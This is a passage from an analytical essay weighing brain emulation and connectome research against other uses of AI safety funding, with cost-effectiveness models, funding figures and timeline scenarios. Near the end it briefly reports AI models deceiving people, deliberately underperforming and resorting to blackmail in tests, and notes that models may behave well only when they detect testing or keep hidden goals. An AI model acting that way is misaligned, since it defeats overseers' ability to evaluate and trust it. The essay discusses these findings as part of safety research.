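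Byrnes draws the opposite lesson in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Some research takes a lot of serial time because each step has to wait for the one before, so extra researchers can't shorten it much. He thinks connectomics is like this and should therefore start now, and that even much cleverer future researchers would be glad to have the data.

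In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he also hoped that getting complete human connectomes early enough would let emulation arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI. With good secrecy and some luck, emulations might then exist for a few years before brain-like AI did. He admitted that emulation might still take years longer. AI builders could substitute artificial parts for whatever they didn't understand in the brain, but emulation builders would have to reproduce those parts accurately. Emulation might also require data that a connectome leaves out, and an emulated adult brain might adapt badly to a different body. Since a human connectome is unlikely before the 2040s, the hope of early emulation is a weak reason to start now. The argument from serial time also applies to much smaller projects.

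Waiting makes sense for work that is mostly software. Paying thousands of people to proofread a mouse brain over the next few years would be a poor use of money if AI could soon do it for almost nothing. A laboratory could image the brain now and trace it later if it kept the images. At the memo's price of $20 a terabyte per month, storing 500 petabytes would cost $120 million a year, or $1.2 million with the hundredfold compression the memo calls plausible.

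Waiting for software is a mistake if the software takes decades to arrive. The fly researcher Gerry Rubin recalled in International Business Times that when he joined Britain's Laboratory of Molecular Biology as a student in 1971, scientists there had bought a giant computer to help assemble the worm's connectome. After about two years they realised that computers were nowhere near powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand. Biologists got the map in 1986, long before a computer could have made it.

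Starting now makes sense for work that takes a long time whoever designs it, such as following synapses for weeks, recording animals as they learn, and finding out how to stain a whole mouse brain evenly. The memo's author doubts that researchers can usefully study plasticity in advance, because doing it well needs AI nearly as capable as advanced AI. But much of the time the memo allows for studying plasticity is for growing and testing neurons, which laboratories can already do. Laboratories that start now might measure the wrong things, but a small study of a few types of neuron could still show whether the plasticity rules depend on pairs of cells, and so whether the full job needs roughly a million measurements or a hundred million.

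For a full human emulation, an early start probably saves a few months at most, because a careful project would still have to test the method on mice and then scan a person. An early start could matter more for the steering circuits. A laboratory that began in January 2027 could finish four three-month rounds of experiments on a circuit by the end of the year. If advanced AI arrived in 2028, its developers could use the results immediately instead of waiting a year.

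## Where safety funding should go under short and long timelines

An early start might save a human emulation project a few months, and research on a steering circuit perhaps a year. AI safety funders have to decide whether that is worth more than what their next dollar or researcher could do elsewhere. Governments and charities may also want to map brains to treat disease or out of curiosity, and a donor could support a mouse connectome for those reasons while giving it nothing from a safety budget.

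### The size of the field

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably below 5,000 even when related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates spending on emulation itself at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If the figure is $30 million, that is about $60,000 a year for each of 500 people. Many of them are presumably funded partly by grants for other work.

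The memo also says that the world spends about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience. This figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which gives it as a twenty-year average without a source. It looks much too low. Mesa (2025), in *Establishing a baseline*, found that NIH funding for neuroscience-related projects rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. Much of that pays for research on diseases, but the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which mainly develops tools and maps circuits, had $680 million in 2023 alone. A footnote in the memo says that Claude doubted the number and preferred $2–4 billion, which is easier to believe. The error hardly affects the memo's estimate of value for money, which uses only spending on emulation.

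American public funding has also become unreliable. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025 (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*). Congress raised it to $429 million for 2026, but $195 million of that came from the 21st Century Cures Act (Society for Neuroscience, 2026), whose funding ends after the 2026 financial year. That would leave $234 million. For the following year, 150 organisations asked for twice that amount, $468 million (The Transmitter, *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*).

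Mesa (2025), in *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, calculated that the NIH awarded 37% fewer new neuroscience grants that year than its average over the previous nine years. A safety donor who gives $10 million to a brain laboratory may therefore only replace money that the government has withdrawn. But the cuts also weaken the memo's argument that the field is too small to spend new money quickly, since trained people with equipment are short of grants.

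### What $100 million buys in the memo's model

The memo's author thinks emulations would come too late and cost too much to matter if companies kept improving AI without restraint. In the author's model, emulations therefore have value only if governments halt AI development after advanced AI arrives and researchers use the halt to build them. The first quantity in the model is how much sooner the researchers would finish if someone had spent an extra $100 million beforehand.

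| Advanced AI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Extra $100 million as a share of the total | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

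If advanced AI arrives later, the field has time to produce more work that will still be useful afterward, but other funders also have time to contribute more. These two effects roughly cancel out in every row except the last.

Finishing early matters only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. Let *h* be the chance that the halt collapses in any month, *T* the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and *D* the number of months saved. The halt has to survive for about *T* months, which has a probability of e^(−hT), and then collapse within the short period *D*, which has a probability of about *hD*. So the chance that the time saved makes a difference is

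h × D × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning that the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. With *D* = 0.3 and *T* = 12, the maximum is

D ÷ (e × T) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

If the halt lasts three months on average, the chance drops to 0.2%, because the halt will almost certainly collapse before the emulations are finished. If it lasts twenty years, the chance is 0.1%, because the emulations will almost certainly be finished anyway. The author settles on 0.3%.

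The author then gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that governments would manage to halt AI, which makes 1% for both. In that world, having emulations before the halt collapses would lower the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

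So $100 million would lower the risk by three chances in a million. The author thinks this is probably not cost-effective.

The memo rates a $10 million grant more favorably than a $100 million one. It says the smaller grant might be worth making because it would save 0.15 months, half as much as the larger. The method in the table gives a lower figure. If the field was going to spend $250 million anyway, an extra $10 million would be 4% of the total and would save about 0.04 months, which makes its value per dollar about the same as the larger grant's. The first few million dollars may well achieve more than the rest in such a small field, but the memo's figure for how much more is an assumption. The table also shows the $100 million grant saving a quarter of a month if AI is three years away, although the author says elsewhere to expect "basically no useful impact" in under five years.

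### The same model with other people's inputs

Few of the memo's critics would accept all of its inputs. The other rows below use invented figures that different people might reasonably prefer.

| Whose inputs | Chance that the time saved matters | Chance of the right world | Risk reduction in that world | Benefit of $100 million, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's author | 0.3% | 1% | 10 points | 3 |
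| Someone who thinks governments almost certainly won't halt AI | 0.3% | 0.1% | 10 points | 0.3 |
| Someone who expects a halt of about a year | 0.9% | 1% | 10 points | 9 |
| Someone who thinks early experiments would save three months | 3% | 1% | 10 points | 30 |
| A keen supporter of emulation | 0.9% | 15% | 20 points | 270 |

The supporter's 15% is a 50% chance that emulations are useful multiplied by a 30% chance of a halt. Using this figure multiplies the benefit by fifteen on its own, five times as much as choosing the best length of halt. A supporter who wants to persuade a funder should therefore focus less on the cost of microscopes and more on what emulated people would do during a halt.

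Even the highest estimates assume that emulated people help as soon as they exist. If they had to work for a year before they could help, *T* would effectively be 24 months, and the highest possible chance that the time saved matters would fall from 0.9% to 0.46%.

The model also omits the harm from faster AI. The same memo estimates that $100 million would bring AI 0.8 days sooner, and calls this negligible. If arriving a year earlier adds one percentage point to the risk, 0.8 days adds about 22 chances in a million, seven times the benefit the memo calculates. On the memo's central figures, the investment does more harm than good if arriving a year earlier adds more than about 0.14 percentage points to the risk. The supporter's estimate of a benefit of 270 in a million would easily outweigh the harm. The memo's estimate of three in a million would also outweigh it if brain research contributes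 nothing to AI, because there would be no speedup. The memo's author thinks this is the single most likely case.

Somebody who expects AI to take decades should add another benefit, since the memo gives no value to emulations that arrive before advanced AI. Suppose that $20 billion of research would create a 45% chance of a human emulation by 2055. An average $100 million would then buy 0.225 percentage points of that chance. With a 20% chance that AI takes until 2055, and the memo's own figures for whether emulations are useful and how much they help,

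0.00225 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000045

This adds 4.5 chances in a million and doesn't require a halt. If AI were certain to arrive in 2055, this would add 22.5 chances in a million. However, other people would have to pay the remaining $19.9 billion.

### Valuing a map of the steering circuits

The memo's figure says nothing about whether the five-brain project that Marblestone and Payne propose is good value. The author even accepts that any useful lessons about reward circuits would arrive long before a finished emulation. A similar rough calculation is possible for the circuits. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives late enough to use the results, and that a reward copied from the brain would lower the risk by one percentage point. If each of the five steps from a map to a well-motivated AI has a chance *p* of succeeding, the benefit is

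p⁵ × 0.5 × 0.01

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all five succeed | Benefit in chances per million |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 840 |
| 50% | 3% | 156 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 12 |
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.6 |

These benefits are for the whole $150 million project, which would pay for the maps but not for most of the experiments afterwards, so the true value per dollar is lower. Even so, circuit maps beat the memo's figure for emulation unless each step is quite unlikely to work. These estimates are very uncertain, because a funder who gives each step a 30% chance should expect a seventieth of the benefit expected by one who gives it 70%, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

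A funder could reduce the uncertainty cheaply by testing the last steps first. Neuroscientists already understand hunger fairly well, so an AI laboratory could design a reward that saturates as hunger does, train a model on it, and see whether the model keeps the intended motive in unfamiliar situations. A failure wouldn't prove that a social reward must fail too, but it would be a good reason not to spend $150 million on maps for AI safety. If the test cost $5 million and had a 30% chance of an encouraging result, the expected cost of the programme would fall from $150 million to

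$5 million + 0.3 × $150 million = $50 million.

### What the money could do instead

Interpretability researchers study the inside of an AI model to find out why it behaves as it does. Researchers in alignment training change how a model is trained so that it acquires the goals its developers intended. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. People who work on governance try to shape laws, company commitments and international agreements.

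| Use of the money | What the work has to wait for | First useful result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Access to a model | Weeks to months | A model may behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested |
| Interpretability | Access to a model's internals | Months | Nobody has a method that reliably detects a concealed goal |
| Alignment training | Training runs and tests | Months | Better behaviour may leave a hidden goal in place |
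| Governance | Politicians and companies | Months to years | An agreement may never come, or may collapse |
| Steering circuits | Breeding, surgery and behaviour | About a year per circuit | The results may not transfer to an AI |
| Mouse connectome | Staining, imaging and proofreading | Mid-2030s | A map doesn't show what a circuit is for |
| Human emulation | Scanning and the rules of plasticity | Late 2040s or later | The copy may not be faithful |

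The times in the first four rows are rough judgements. Marblestone and Payne argue for brain mapping by citing recent tests in which AI models deceived people, deliberately underperformed or resorted to blackmail. These results also support the case for evaluation, which revealed the problem in existing models without brain mapping.

Funders should be as realistic about the alternatives to brain research as they are about brain research itself. Finding a problem in a model is easier than fixing it. Marblestone and Payne are right that training a model to give better answers may not change its hidden goals, and interpretability has the gap shown in the table. But in the one direct comparison described earlier, adversarial training protected an image-recognition network better than matching the network to a simulated brain did.

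If the memo's figure for emulation is right, spending $100 million on it would lower the risk by only about three in a million, and other safety work could easily do better. If the same money spent on interpretability research had just a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a method that lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would lower the risk by an average of ten in a million, about three times as much. Governance looks better still. If a halt to AI would lower the risk by ten percentage points, a $100 million campaign would match emulation by raising the chance of a halt from 10% to 10.003%. A campaign could backfire and make a halt less likely, but a well-run one should raise the chance by more than that. A halt would also make emulation more valuable, so even people who want emulations have a reason to fund governance first.

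Spending $100 million would transform emulation research, but that doesn't mean it would lower the risk. Supporters of emulation can reply that AI companies already spend heavily on making models behave, so another dollar there changes little, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that any funder entering the field "can have outsized impact". But in the first row of the memo's table, the donor provides half of all the money and saves about a week.

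Interpretability and alignment training happen almost entirely on computers, so AI can speed up most of the work, whereas brain research still has to wait for cells and tissue. This may be a reason to start brain research now and leave some of the computer work until AI can do it. At least part of the computer work has to be done sooner, because people need some way to check an AI before they let it do their safety research.

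### If advanced AI is less than five years away

Under short timelines, a map of the mouse brain would not be ready before advanced AI arrives, and human brain emulation would not be close. Almost all safety funding should therefore go to research on existing AI models and to governance. Advanced AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's models, so methods developed on them are more likely to work on it.

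Only small brain research projects have a reasonable chance of helping in time. A laboratory that already records from the hypothalamus could finish experiments on one or two circuits, and an AI laboratory could test rewards that saturate. Neither project needs a new institute or a whole-brain map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists what different sums could buy, and most of the cheapest projects could also start quickly.

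| Rough price | Projects in the list | What a safety funder might learn |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | Benchmarks for brain models, surveys of missing data | Whether a claimed "emulation" is one |
| $1 million or more | Better recordings of worms, flies and fish; tissue with about 100 kinds of molecule labelled | Which measurements predict a neuron's activity |
| $10 million or more | Ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain; 5–20 insects recorded and scanned; first studies of plasticity | How some steering circuits connect, and how complicated the rules of learning are |
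| $100 million or more | A first mouse connectome; an insect-scale emulation | Whether the methods work on a whole brain |
| $1 billion or more | A mouse emulation; partial human connectomes | Whether they work on a mammal |

The list is meant to advance emulation, so a project's place on it is not evidence that the project helps safety. The cheapest projects mostly help a funder decide whether to pay for the more expensive ones, which still has some value.

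### If advanced AI is five to fifteen years away

The $10 million projects become more interesting in this range of timelines. One could map ten cubic millimetres of hypothalamus and brainstem instead of more cortex, and in much of the range the map would be ready several years before advanced AI arrives. Another, a pilot study of plasticity, could show whether the full set of experiments would cost $100 million or $10 billion. If they would cost $10 billion, funders could stop treating human emulation as a serious safety plan.

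A whole mouse connectome might be finished a few years before or after advanced AI arrives. Funding it would probably be a poor use of safety money unless the test of brain-like rewards had gone well. Medical funders have their own reasons to pay for it, and the price will probably fall.

### If advanced AI is more than fifteen years away

Many more projects make sense if timelines are long. Researchers would have time to map a mouse's brain, study its social drives over many generations and perhaps emulate a person. Research on today's AI models would be less valuable, because developers may be using quite different designs by the time advanced AI arrives.

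A funder who expects long timelines doesn't have to spend most of the money now. If advanced AI still looks distant in 2031, the funder can expand brain research then, with cheaper microscopes and better software. If AI arrives sooner than expected, money already spent on a map of the mouse brain can't be recovered. Only work that can't be hurried later, such as training specialists and following animals for years, needs funding now.

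Nobody knows which of these cases is the real one. To get a rough overall figure, suppose a funder would give brain research nothing if AI were less than five years away, 2% of the safety budget if it were five to fifteen years away, and 10% if it were later. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is

(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 2%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2.6%

The percentages are judgements, and the option to wait is a reason to choose lower ones. For a budget of $100 million a year, $1 million to $2 million for brain research seems about right. That would pay for the reward test and some circuit experiments over several years, but not for a connectome.

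### A small hedge or none

People who want to spend a little on brain research usually think of it as insurance in case alignment fails. Like good insurance, emulation would be most valuable after alignment had failed and governments had halted AI because nobody could make it safe. But it would not help in most of the disasters it is supposed to cover, since an AI catastrophe without a halt would leave no time to build an emulation.

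*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a different reason to spend nothing. If partial success does harm and is much more likely than full success, a small grant is no safer than a large one, because it funds the early, harmful part of the research without reaching the part that brings the benefit. This is a strong objection to a small emulation programme, but a much weaker one to experiments on a single steering circuit, which can be useful on their own. Byrnes makes nearly the same distinction in a reply to the essay, where he counts certain connectomics projects among the things he is most enthusiastic about.

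Brain research also has to compete with other hedges. A donor who likes long shots could fund unusual approaches to interpretability, or plans to keep a halt in force once governments had agreed to one. Nearly any of these looks better than brain research on the memo's figures for emulation, though brain research can compete on the more hopeful figures for circuits.

### Whether specialists should change field

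Money can move between fields in a day, but people take longer. Suppose a researcher does *b* units of good a year in brain research and would do *a* units a year in another kind of safety work after *r* years of retraining. If advanced AI is *Y* years away, changing field is better when

a ÷ b > Y ÷ (Y − r)

If retraining takes one year and advanced AI is three years away, the new work has to be at least 1.5 times as valuable as the current work to justify switching. If AI is ten years away, it has to be only 1.11 times as valuable. Short timelines therefore seem to favour staying put, unless the current project can't finish before AI arrives. In that case its safety value, *b*, is close to zero, and almost any competent work on existing AI is better.

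It also depends on the specialist's skills. People who write neuron-tracing software already know machine learning and could probably switch in months. Researchers who record from brains have experience relevant to interpretability, which borrows some of their methods, and they may be quicker to notice when a striking pattern explains nothing. An expert in staining tissue would have to learn far more and might do more good by working on the steering circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues write that in such a small field, each person's presence or absence can change the field's direction. Losing a good microscopist would therefore hurt brain research more than gaining a novice would help AI evaluation.

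The career adviser 80,000 Hours rates emulation "sometimes recommended", meaning it would like more people to work in the area but thinks they might do even more good on its top priorities. It is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall. It thinks trying to settle that second question could be extremely valuable, and knew of nobody working on it full time. Working on that question is a sensible job for a specialist who has doubts about the safety case but wants to stay in the field.

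### What funders and researchers have done

Foresight Institute has gone furthest in treating emulation as safety work. It runs workshops and has set up grant programmes for neurotechnology and emulation, supported by an endowment that is also meant to pay for a grand prize for achieving emulation. It deliberately supports several approaches. According to the project's website, it was also one of three funders of the 2025 survey, with Fieldcrest Ventures and Schons's own company. These funders have an interest in the survey's optimistic claims about what new donors could achieve, though that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

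The BRAIN Initiative made NeuroAI one of its four priorities for the next decade. According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, the aim is to use AI to understand neural circuits and then use the circuits to improve AI algorithms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, so a safety funder shouldn't assume that public money for NeuroAI will fund safety research. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, doubts that the initiative can add much when industry already invests so heavily. Joshua Sanes of Harvard expects that the United States won't reach the programme's goals within ten years if its politics continues as it is.

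The researcher Schons lost confidence in the safety motive that had first drawn him to brain emulation, even as he became more optimistic about the technology. In 2023 he found the idea of emulating a brain absurd. After he and his colleagues had spent more than 3,500 hours on the subject and talked to over fifty researchers, he thought people alive today would probably see a human brain running on a computer. He still wants somebody to spend about $100 million on emulating an insect or a young fish, but now mainly for what scientists would learn.
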